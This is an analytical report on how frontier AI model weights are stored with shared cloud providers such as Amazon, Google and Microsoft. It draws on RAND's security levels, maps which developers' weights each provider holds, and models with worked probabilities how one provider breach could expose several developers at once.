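# Shared cloud providers and the joint exposure of frontier AI model weights

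## Model weights, cloud tenancy and the question of joint theft

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability. Most of them keep the weights of their best models secret, but few own all the machines that store them. They rent computing in data centres from companies called cloud providers. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and each now does business with more than one frontier developer. A break-in at one of them could therefore, in principle, lead to joint theft, meaning the theft of two or more developers' weights through one breach.

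### What a thief would be taking

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the training data. The developer ends up with a very long list of weights and an architecture, which is a much shorter description of how the weights combine. Nearly all the money goes into producing the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Those models and prices are old, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. Besides the weights, the thief needs suitable chips and the architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

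An open release gives some idea of how quickly outsiders can put model weights to use. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. When Willison (2026) noted the release in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, seven hosting companies were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. A thief would start with less help, because Moonshot wanted people to run K3 and published its design.

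K3 is also a decent guide to the size of closed models, which their developers don't publish. Willison gives 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers) and a download of 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. At the more traditional sixteen bits, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts K3's successor in the "3T-class", so the scale has not changed much. A few terabytes is a reasonable working figure for a frontier model, though an unreleased one could be a good deal bigger.

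K3's weights fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a ten-gigabit connection would carry them out of a building in about 21 minutes. But they are far too large to memorise or email, and RAND treats their size as an advantage for the defender. It suggests, among other measures, letting researchers work with the weights only through a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, a rate at which copying out K3 would take about 445 years.

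RAND advises defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its real size, because a thief may be content with a version compressed to four bits per weight, or with a quarter of the file. Even then, the theft would take over 40 years. But a cap of this sort protects only the route on which it is installed, and a second copy of the weights on an ordinary storage server has no cap.

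### Why theft is unlike other losses

A developer may not notice the theft of its model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place and the service running. By contrast, the owner of a data centre knows within minutes when it fails, and the loss ends when service returns. RAND wrote that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who remain in a system, last for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a publicly known theft by a state is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

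A company can change leaked passwords, but it can't take back or alter model weights copied to someone else's disk. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both cases were discovered because the files appeared in public, which a spy would take care to avoid.

A developer still has some legal remedies after its weights are stolen. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, writing about openly released weights, observed that people who run a model on their own computers escape the monitoring that comes with access through a developer's website or programming interface, but that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where take-down requests are more effective. Such requests may help somewhat against a criminal who has to rent chips, but they are little help against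 a government with its own data centres. The victim benefits more from the passage of time, because a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares model weights, as targets for theft, with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Stolen weights give a thief immediate capability with no further research. A stolen insight may be worth more in the long run because it can improve model after model, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. Insights also leak through conversations, documents and glimpsed screens, whereas weights are a digital file that has to be on a machine. For frontier developers, that machine often belongs to a cloud provider.

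### Who controls what on rented machines

A cloud provider's customer is called a tenant, and its systems run on the provider's infrastructure alongside those of other customers. The tenant and the provider each control some of the protections for the tenant's data.

The provider has the buildings, guards, power and network. It owns the servers and chips and maintains their firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Where several tenants share one physical machine, the provider also runs the hypervisor, the program that divides the machine and keeps the tenants apart. Every tenant uses the provider's administration systems to create machines, attach storage and prove its identity. The provider's staff maintain these systems, and some staff need powerful access to do so.

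The tenant decides which of its employees have accounts and what those accounts may do, which software runs on the rented machines, where copies of the data go and whether to encrypt them.

A tenant can usually decide who may use an encryption key, but the service that stores and applies the key often runs on the provider's equipment. Ordinary encryption also can't protect a model's weights while the model is running, because the provider's chip needs the unencrypted weights in memory. Confidential computing is meant to solve this by having the hardware protect data during use. RAND's experts strongly favoured it, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

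A large AI developer often rents whole machines, or whole buildings full of them, so it has less reason than a small firm to worry about a stranger's program running on the same server. But even a developer that rents a whole building may still share the provider's administration systems and staff with other tenants.

How many tenants an intrusion exposes depends on where the intruder gets in. Someone who steals a password from an engineer at one developer has broken into one tenant's account. A provider breach is an intrusion into systems the provider runs, which other tenants may also depend on. RAND's catalogue of past attacks includes two examples from Microsoft's cloud, ChaosDB and Storm-0558, each of which put many customers' accounts within an attacker's reach.

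Renting from a cloud provider can still be a reasonable choice. RAND argues that organisations gain a range of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and that a firm with a modest security budget does better with established products than with ones it builds itself. A developer that moved its weights into a badly run server room would avoid the shared risk but probably make theft easier.

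### Three ways weights come to be with a provider

The first way weights end up in a cloud provider's data center is through training. A developer rents a cluster, thousands of chips wired together to work as one machine, and produces the weights there. A long training run saves its progress at intervals, so storage fills up with checkpoints, which are complete copies of the unfinished model. The late ones are nearly as good as the final version. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) stresses how much value is concentrated at such a site, which holds training data and proprietary algorithms as well as weights.

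A developer may also rent machines to run its own service. Its chatbot and API must be available to customers around the clock, so it loads finished weights onto many machines, often in several regions. The developer operates the software and controls who has access. Running the service involves fewer versions of the model than training does, but the weights are stored in more places, all of which need a connection to the outside world.

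The third way is resale through the hyperscalers' model catalogues, where the developer supplies a model and the provider sells access to it, charging businesses on their existing cloud bills. In the fullest version of this arrangement, the provider also runs the model on machines it administers, and the developer gives up much of its day-to-day control over that copy. In some deals, the developer keeps operating the machines that run the model.

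RAND's five environments in which a model needs protection don't correspond exactly to these three. They are training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model independently. To the customer, resale through a catalogue looks like public access, but for the developer it is closer to on-premises deployment, because another company has the weights.

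One developer can use all three routes with one provider, or different routes with different providers. Each route adds copies of the weights, and securing one copy well is of limited use if a thief can target another. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a separate attack vector.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier AI companies, and searched for real incidents. It identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, supply chain attacks and military takeover. Experts then judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). The report's five security levels (SL1 to SL5)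 correspond to these classes, so a system at SL3 should probably stop an OC3 attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

The table sets the attackers beside the parts of each level that bear most on hosting. Budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Examples | Hosting and storage at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: standard cloud services, best-effort encryption |
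| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: standard cloud data centres, with keys in a key management system |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3: a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, and no machines in common with other organisations |
| OC4 | 100 people, one year, $10 million, plus state resources | Many state-sponsored groups | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing when available |
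| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Up to SL2, a developer can use the same cloud as everyone else. From SL3, RAND calls for a separate one, and its example is GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work, instead of standard AWS. Amazon still runs GovCloud, so a developer that moves there is separated from ordinary tenants but not from the provider, and two developers that both move there share a cloud again. SL3 also rules out access to the weights by any third-party service, which, read literally, is hard to reconcile with resale through a catalogue.

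These are calibrated opinions, not measurements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their views on supply chain attacks also varied widely, which is unfortunate here because RAND includes in that category the services an organisation depends on, such as cloud services.

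Later RAND work has built on the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and drew up parallel levels for algorithmic insights, with 44 attack vectors. In 2024 RAND had called SL5 currently impossible, but *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for sites that only run trained models, and argues that developers could build it today with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it would not suit an ordinary commercial service.

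More than 50 participants, including data centre operators, are working on a roadmap and a standard for putting the top level into practice, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, calls for a national effort to reach that level. The US standards agency NIST has also drafted recommendations specifically for AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

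### From one developer to several

RAND's 2024 analysis considers AI developers one at a time. It covers what an AI organisation can do for its own security, and its feasibility scores estimate whether a single operation would succeed against a single company. It treats the cloud provider as a supplier, and from SL3 upward, any supplier that could access sensitive material must match the developer's own security.

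That approach is sensible for advising one company's security team. But suppose three developers each follow it, and each concludes that a breach of its provider is unlikely and tolerable. If all three use the same provider, they have assessed the same event three times, and none has any reason to consider what happens to the other two. Their exposure may be correlated, meaning that one developer's loss makes another's more likely because both depend on the same thing. Whether it is correlated depends on which weights are stored where, and on whether an intruder who got into the provider's own systems could move from one developer's weights to another's.

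## Which developers' weights sit with which providers

OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude) now each have unpublished weights on all three hyperscalers' machines. As late as April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud provider with the right to distribute OpenAI's models. The evidence for where weights sit is uneven, though, because companies use much the same language to announce three different arrangements.

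A model's weights can be stolen from a provider only if the provider's machines hold a copy. Contracted capacity means that a developer has agreed to rent chips, sometimes years before the provider installs them. A catalogue listing means that a provider's customers can buy access to a model, which may be running somewhere else. A confirmed copy means that the developer or the provider has stated that the model runs on the provider's machines.

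A provider can list a model in its catalogue without holding a copy of the weights, as Anthropic's dealings with Microsoft show. Claude joined Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue, on 18 November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Five months later, a customer on Microsoft's help forum, Sondre (2026), pointed out in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* that these models still ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic, whereas Amazon and Google ran Claude on their own. By June there was a second option, in which Azure, Microsoft's cloud, did the "GPU inference", according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). Inference means running a finished model, so Azure's chips had to hold the weights for this option.

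Even so, only seven of the 18 models listed in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* can run on Azure. The seven include Opus 5.5 but exclude Fable 5.2 and the limited-access Mythos 5.2. When a Foundry customer uses Fable 5.2, Microsoft bills the customer, but the model runs on "Anthropic infrastructure". Anthropic rents most of its computing, so this infrastructure may well belong to one of Microsoft's competitors.

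### From one cloud to three

Under exclusive hosting, a developer's weights sit with only one provider. OpenAI's early dependence on Microsoft came close to this, but began to loosen well before 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI first turned to Oracle for extra chips and then, in March 2025, signed a five-year, $12 billion deal with CoreWeave, a company that runs data centres for AI. OpenAI next turned to Google, and The Decoder reported that it would use Google's cloud for ChatGPT and its API in several countries, including the US, Japan and the UK.

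OpenAI could therefore rent from other clouds, but it couldn't yet sell its API through them, because Microsoft had the exclusive right to distribute it through a cloud. According to *死对头牵手！GPT住进Gemini家，OpenAI半年集齐三大云*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the two companies ended that exclusivity on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products became non-exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and new OpenAI products still go to Azure first.

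One day after the exclusivity ended, Amazon announced plans to host OpenAI's models (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). The models became generally available in Amazon's Bedrock catalogue on 1 June. On 21 October, OpenAI and Google announced that the models were also coming to Google Cloud.

For commercial reasons, several developers have each placed copies of their weights with the same set of providers. Large companies often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider, and they can count OpenAI models bought through that provider towards the commitment. *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, on the "massive loyal customer bases" that the clouds offer. Every developer selling to businesses has the same reason to be in every provider's catalogue,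 regardless of how sharing a provider affects the risk of theft.

Some of these sales don't require a new copy of the weights. Haranas reports that US customers can buy access to OpenAI's API through Oracle's marketplace, and that OpenAI supplies ChatGPT Enterprise directly to customers who buy it through Amazon's marketplace. For Bedrock, however, there is good evidence of a copy on Amazon's machines. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 runs on Bedrock's own inference engine. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "running on Bedrock" and named Astra, the top tier of its GPT-6 family, among the models that developers can use there.

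### Do OpenAI's models run on Google's hardware?

Google could in principle offer OpenAI's models through its catalogue, Model Garden, without hosting their weights, by passing each request on to machines that OpenAI rents elsewhere. OpenAI's announcement doesn't rule this out. Its promise of "native access" to the models, backed by Google's "high-performance infrastructure", could describe either arrangement.

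Google stated more specifically that OpenAI's models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure behind isolated gateways, as reported in Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). On that description, the gateways control traffic to models inside Google's cloud and do not relay it to OpenAI's. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that Google Cloud processes the model requests when programmers connect OpenAI's coding tool Codex to Google's platform.

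Google's machines very probably hold copies of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the three models in the launch. The main evidence is Google's own description of its product, which Google has little reason to get wrong. The scale is small so far, although a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. The October launch was a private preview for selected business customers, and in late November Kapase still spoke of "a few pilots with a few customers".

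In October, Google listed confidential computing, a hardware protection for data in use, as "coming soon", so the preview started without it. Neither company has said whose engineers operate the serving stack, the software that loads the weights and answers requests.

OpenAI's proprietary weights probably reached Google well before the October announcement. If the 2025 plan for ChatGPT and the API went ahead, Google's machines already held OpenAI models that no Google customer could buy. Google Cloud's documentation shows that the OpenAI models in its catalogue before October were gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes. A count of catalogue entries in 2025 would therefore have missed any proprietary weights Google held, which are the ones at risk of theft.

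### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic has more suppliers than most developers, and had to describe them to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. It filed the form on 26 October 2026. According to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (*Fortune*, 2026), the 318-page prospectus names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three main cloud suppliers. The prospectus also discloses deals with SpaceX, signed between May and October, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns.

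Anthropic also has smaller suppliers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reported a six-year contract with a new company, Volta, and listed CoreWeave among the existing suppliers. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres for its own use.

These sums are a poor guide to where the weights are today. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future computing and infrastructure, and $125 billion to $150 billion of that is for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031. The prospectus's description of software that assigns work to different chips across cloud providers is more useful, because it implies that several providers have copies of the weights at once. An outsider can't tell from the description which models each provider has.

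The evidence is better for the hyperscalers, because customers need to know who handles their data. AWS operates the infrastructure that runs Claude on Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic runs the separate Claude Platform on AWS service itself, while Amazon provides the login and billing. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* places that service's data processing "outside the AWS boundary". This makes Anthropic responsible for the data, but Amazon may still own the hardware, since Anthropic rents a great deal of hardware from it.

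Anthropic also states that the Claude Platform on AWS, Claude on Bedrock and Anthropic's own API draw on separate pools of capacity. Each pool needs weights, so a model sold through all three has at least three sets of copies.

Google Cloud likewise sells Claude in two forms. Anthropic operates one, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states that its "Inference runs on Google Cloud". Google operates the other, which includes both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google itself therefore serves the two models that Microsoft can't yet run on Azure. Google Cloud calls Fable 5.2 Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work.

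### Providers with models of their own

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex". All three supply it, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that shape how they compete with it. This warning is about commercial knowledge, and Anthropic does not accuse any supplier in it of looking at the weights.

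Google is the clearest case of a provider that is also a frontier developer, since its Gemini models compete directly with GPT and Claude. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, also owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Microsoft trains its own models and holds a licence to OpenAI's in addition to hosting them. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon launched an open-weight model, meaning one with downloadable weights, at its annual conference in December 2026.

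A provider breach can therefore threaten the provider's own weights along with those of its tenants. Google has a strong reason to defend data centres that contain Gemini, probably a stronger one than a company that only rents out machines. But a spy who wants Gemini might now also find Claude and GPT at the same company, which makes an expensive operation against Google more worthwhile. It's hard to say which effect is larger without knowing how far Google separates its own models from its tenants'.

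Google's weights are also held outside its own data centres. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a product that puts Gemini in customers' data centres, though Google may still control the equipment. Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partner* describes access to Gemini through Oracle's cloud but does not make clear whose machines run the model.

The evidence for the remaining developers is thin. Opper's *Google Cloud*, a page by a company that resells access to models, lists Grok and Meta's Llama in Google's catalogue beside Gemini and Claude. AI Radar, a site that summarises Amazon's announcements, names Meta and Mistral among Bedrock's model suppliers. Meta publishes Llama's weights and Mistral publishes many of its own, so a thief gains nothing by stealing those copies. The same is true of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other Chinese models that anyone can download.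 The weights that matter here are those that Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers keep private, and their location is unknown.

### The map in December 2026

The table combines this evidence. "Resale" applies regardless of who operates the model, and "capacity" means a contract or reported use with no public account of what runs there. Entries for a company's own models on its own machines are safe presumptions. A copy may still exist where a cell is marked "unknown".

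| Developer | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Other providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Resale, confirmed copy | Resale, confirmed by Google; own service, announced in 2025 | Own service and resale; training likely | Oracle and CoreWeave: capacity, use unknown |
| Anthropic | Resale, confirmed copy; training or own service likely | Resale, confirmed copies including the top models; training or own service likely | Resale, confirmed copies of some models | SpaceX, CoreWeave and Volta: capacity, use unknown |
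| Google | Unknown | Training and own service | Unknown | Oracle: resale, copy unconfirmed; customers' data centres: resale |
| Meta | Resale of published weights; otherwise unknown | Resale of published weights; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Unknown | Resale, on a reseller's word only | Unknown | SpaceX: training and own service |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Training and own service | Unknown |
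| Amazon | Training and own service | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Resale, copy of unpublished weights unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leading Chinese developers | Unknown for unpublished weights | Unknown for unpublished weights | Unknown for unpublished weights | Published weights with many hosts; otherwise unknown |

The public record is weakest on training. Resale produces documentation because customers ask where their data goes, but nobody outside needs to know where a developer trains its next model. Public sources do not show which provider holds the checkpoints of OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models, which might be the weights a thief wants most. The table would not distinguish a provider that holds all of a developer's unreleased models from one that holds only last year's small model.

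The record also doesn't show how many copies each provider has, which regions they are in, or who controls the encryption keys. Nor does it show whether two developers' weights in one provider's cloud depend on the same administration systems. Two developers' names in the same column mean only that the provider holds both sets of weights.

### How many developers each provider holds

Counting only unpublished weights, and including each provider's own, gives the following totals.

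| Provider | Known to hold, or its own | Likely to hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | None | 3 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic | None | 3 |
| Amazon | Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic | None | 3 |
| SpaceX | xAI | Anthropic | 2 |
| CoreWeave | None | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| Oracle | None | OpenAI | 1 |

Amazon's total is the least certain of the top three. Its newest model is open-weight, so the total reaches three only if Amazon also has unpublished models worth stealing. Google's total would rise to four if the listing of Grok means there is a copy on Google's machines, and Oracle's would rise to two if Oracle runs Gemini itself. Volta could join the list with Anthropic's weights once its contract is in use.

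Providers with equal totals hold different models. Google has its own Gemini models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though Astra was still in preview there in November. Microsoft has OpenAI's models but no Anthropic model above Opus 5.5. Of the six providers, Google is the only one known to hold top models from three leading developers. Every hyperscaler holds weights from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and CoreWeave probably does too, so a thief who wanted both companies' weights would have at least three providers to choose from.

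## What correlated exposure is and when it is worse than separate exposure

If a shared provider is exactly as hard to break into as a separate one, storing several developers' weights with it leaves the average number of thefts per year the same as storing each developer's weights with a different provider. Sharing only makes the thefts more likely to happen together. Whether that is worse depends on how much more harm three thefts do than one.

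### A definition in probabilities

Two developers' exposure is correlated when the chance that both lose their weights in a given year is higher than the product of their separate chances. If the losses are unrelated, the chance of both equals that product, just as two fair coins both come up heads a quarter of the time.

When two developers share a provider, their joint risk depends on the yearly probability of a provider breach (b) and each developer's reach (r), which is the probability that a breach yields that developer's usable weights. Each developer loses its weights through the provider with probability b × r. If the two thefts are independent once a breach has happened, both developers lose their weights with probability b × r₁ × r₂. If the two losses were entirely unrelated, the probability would be b × r₁ × b × r₂, which is only b times as large. So if the provider has a 2% yearly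 chance of a breach, joint theft is 50 times as likely as it would be if the losses were unrelated.

The factor of 50 doesn't depend on reach, as long as neither reach is zero. It grows as the provider gets safer, rising to 1,000 when the chance of a breach is 0.1%. Joint theft is much rarer in that case, so a strong correlation doesn't by itself mean that the danger is high. If a breach can't yield usable weights from one of the developers, perhaps because the thief gets only encrypted files, the two developers have no correlated exposure through that provider, even if it holds both sets of weights.

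### Concentration, cascades and systemic risk

A measure of market concentration can't show whether developers' exposure is correlated. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and anything above 2,500 counts as very concentrated. A cloud market with three equal providers would score about 3,333, but if three frontier developers each used a different provider, a breach of one provider would expose only one developer. A market with twenty equal providers would score only 500, but all three developers might still rent from the same one.

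In a cascade, one failure triggers the next. DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, a report from a research unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, describes a 2012 storm near Washington that cut power to an Amazon data centre. The power cut took down Heroku, a hosting company that ran on Amazon's machines, and with it the websites built on Heroku. In Google's outage of December 2020, an error in allocating storage disabled the service that checks users' identities. Gmail, YouTube and Google Drive all went down for about 45 minutes because each relied on that service, not because one of them brought down the others.

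Joint theft through a provider would resemble the Google outage. Thefts could also conceivably cascade, since a thief could use one developer's stolen model to help break into another developer, but the two wouldn't need to share a provider for that.

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure damages a whole system, such as banking, as well as the firms it hits directly. Two small developers could have strongly correlated exposure without endangering anyone else, while a single theft from the strongest developer might do systemic damage without any correlation.

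### What engineers learned from backup pumps

Reliability engineers have studied shared causes of failure for decades, especially in nuclear power. A plant has more than one cooling pump so that it can survive the failure of any one of them. If each pump fails one time in 100 when needed and the failures are unrelated, two pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But a flood can disable both, or a technician can make the same mistake on both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several parts fail, without one part's failure triggering the next.

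The simplest way to account for shared causes of failure is the beta-factor model, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. It splits each part's failure probability into a portion from causes that affect only that part and a portion from causes that disable every part at once. Beta is the shared portion as a fraction of the total. With a beta of 10%, the two pumps fail together on roughly one demand in 1,000, about ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

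The same arithmetic applies to weights. Suppose that each of three developers has a 2% yearly chance of losing its weights, and that nine tenths of this risk comes from its own stolen passwords, bribed employees and unpatched software. The other tenth, 0.2%, comes from a provider that all three share. If the developers' losses were independent, the chance of all three losing their weights in the same year would be 0.0008%. The shared provider raises it to about 0.2%, or 250 times as high. Each developer's security team could reasonably treat the provider as a minor risk, yet it would account for nearly all the risk of all three losing their weights in the same year.

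The beta-factor model assumes that the shared cause disables everything at once, which for weights means exposing all of them. The multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models also allow for a cause that disables only some parts, such as two out of three, so they fit a cloud provider better, but they need more data. Engineers estimate these factors from records of past equipment failures, and weight theft has no such record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases as of December 2025.

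### The quarrel over software monocultures

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) defines a monoculture as an environment in which most systems run apparently identical software. A monoculture can create correlated exposure without a shared provider. If three providers used the same flawed program to keep tenants apart, one method of attack might work against developers that had deliberately chosen different clouds. Beta would then be above zero for those developers.

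The importance of monocultures has been in dispute since 2003, when a group of security experts including Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier called them dangerous and Microsoft their largest creator. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found flaws in that argument, including that a common weakness rarely affects everyone who has it. The Storm worm, a malicious program, infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have infected, so its reach, in the terms used here, was at most about 1%. Updated antivirus software, locked-down networks or some other difference protected the rest.

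Developers that share a provider may differ in similar ways, for example in who controls their encryption keys. But the comparison with Storm probably understates the risk, because a worm that fails against one computer moves on to the next, whereas a team of spies with a year to spend and three targets would study what had stopped it and try something else.

Schneider's report came out of a 2007 workshop held for the US Air Force, which was about to create a monoculture by putting nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's advice depended on the type of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, and a monoculture reduces them because experts can work out one safe set-up for every machine. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and a monoculture makes them worse because every machine has the same flaws. Trust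 attacks exploit a system's assumptions about whom it can rely on, and the workshop warned that diverse machines raise the risk that one compromised system opens up the rest of its network.

The workshop recommended going ahead with the monoculture and adding artificial diversity, which means automatically rearranging each copy of a program so that an attack that works on one copy fails on the next. The rearrangement might, for instance, change where the program stores things in memory. Birman and Schneider (2009) defended the same combination in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* after considering how attackers would react to it.

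An attack on a rearranged program often crashes it. The workshop counted this as a drawback, because the Air Force needs its computers to keep running in combat. For model weights, a temporary outage would be better than a theft, which cannot be undone. The protection is only probabilistic, though, and it does not stop an intruder who logs in with a provider administrator's stolen credentials.

The workshop didn't study servers in any depth, but Schneider's report warns about hypervisors, which let several servers share one machine. An attacker who compromises a hypervisor gets all the servers it hosts, so this is a "high-payoff compromise".

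### Three developers on one provider or three

In this illustrative example, three developers each use one provider, and each provider has a 2% yearly chance of a breach in which weights are stolen. The probabilities are not estimates for any real company.

If the three developers use separate providers, each has a 98% chance of avoiding theft in a given year, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The chance that all three lose their weights is 0.02³, or 0.0008%. If they share one provider and a breach has full reach, there is a 2% chance that all three lose their weights and a 98% chance that none do. The expected number of developers that lose their weights in a year is 3 × 0.02, or 0.06, in both cases.

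Full reach is an extreme assumption. In the last row of the table, the shared provider has a 4% chance of a breach and a reach of 50%, meaning that a breach has an independent 50% chance of exposing each developer's weights.

| Arrangement | Exactly one theft | Exactly two | All three | At least one | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate providers, 2% breach chance, full reach | 5.8% | 0.12% | 0.0008% | 5.9% | 0.06 |
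| One provider, 2% breach chance, full reach | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0.06 |
| One provider, 4% breach chance, 50% reach | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.06 |

The average is the same in every row, so correlation by itself changes only the spread of outcomes. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 45% with separate providers and 18% with a shared provider that has full reach. But the chance that all three developers lose their weights in that time, not necessarily in the same year, is 0.6% with separate providers and 18% with the shared one.

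The result in the last row also depends on the coin tosses being separate. Suppose instead that half of all breaches give the thief access to all three developers' weights, while the other half yield nothing. Each developer's reach is still 50%, but the chance of losing all three sets of weights rises from 0.5% to 2%. Working out the risk of joint theft therefore requires knowing both each developer's reach and whether the same step in an intrusion would expose all of their weights.

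Each developer has the same 2% chance of losing its weights in every row, so a developer that considers only its own risk has no reason to prefer one arrangement to another. It might even prefer to share a provider, since a theft that also hits its competitors does less damage to its competitive position. Any extra harm from thefts happening together would fall mostly on others.

### How harm grows with the number of thefts

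To compare the arrangements, we need to put a figure on the harm from one, two and three thefts. In the table below, a single theft always causes 100 units of harm. Each further theft adds little in the flat case, another 100 units in the proportional case, and much more than that in the steep case. The entries show expected harm per year.

| Arrangement | Flat (100, 110, 120) | Proportional (100, 200, 300) | Steep (100, 300, 900) |
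|---|---|---|---|
| Separate providers | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| One provider, full reach | 2.4 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| One provider, 50% reach | 3.8 | 6.0 | 10.5 |

Sharing a provider cuts the expected loss by more than half if harm stays flat as more sets of weights are stolen, and triples it if harm rises steeply. The harm assigned to two thefts hardly affects the comparison with full reach, because a double theft is rare on separate providers. Sharing is worse if losing all three sets of weights is more than about three times as bad as losing one.

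The nuclear plant is an extreme case of harm that rises steeply as more parts fail. Losing one pump does almost no harm as long as another one works, but losing all of them could be a disaster, which is why engineers worry so much about common causes of failure. Schneier's case against diversity in an office network assumes the opposite, that a single break-in is enough to ruin the owner. An attacker can choose the weakest of several different systems, so under that assumption diversity only adds more ways in.

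There is a good argument that stealing more models adds fairly little harm after the first. A criminal who wants help writing malicious software needs only one capable model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves wouldn't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers to deploy their models safely. These dangers all arise from the first theft. A second model of similar ability might be better at some tasks, but the thief has a limited number of chips, and chips that are running one model can't run the other.

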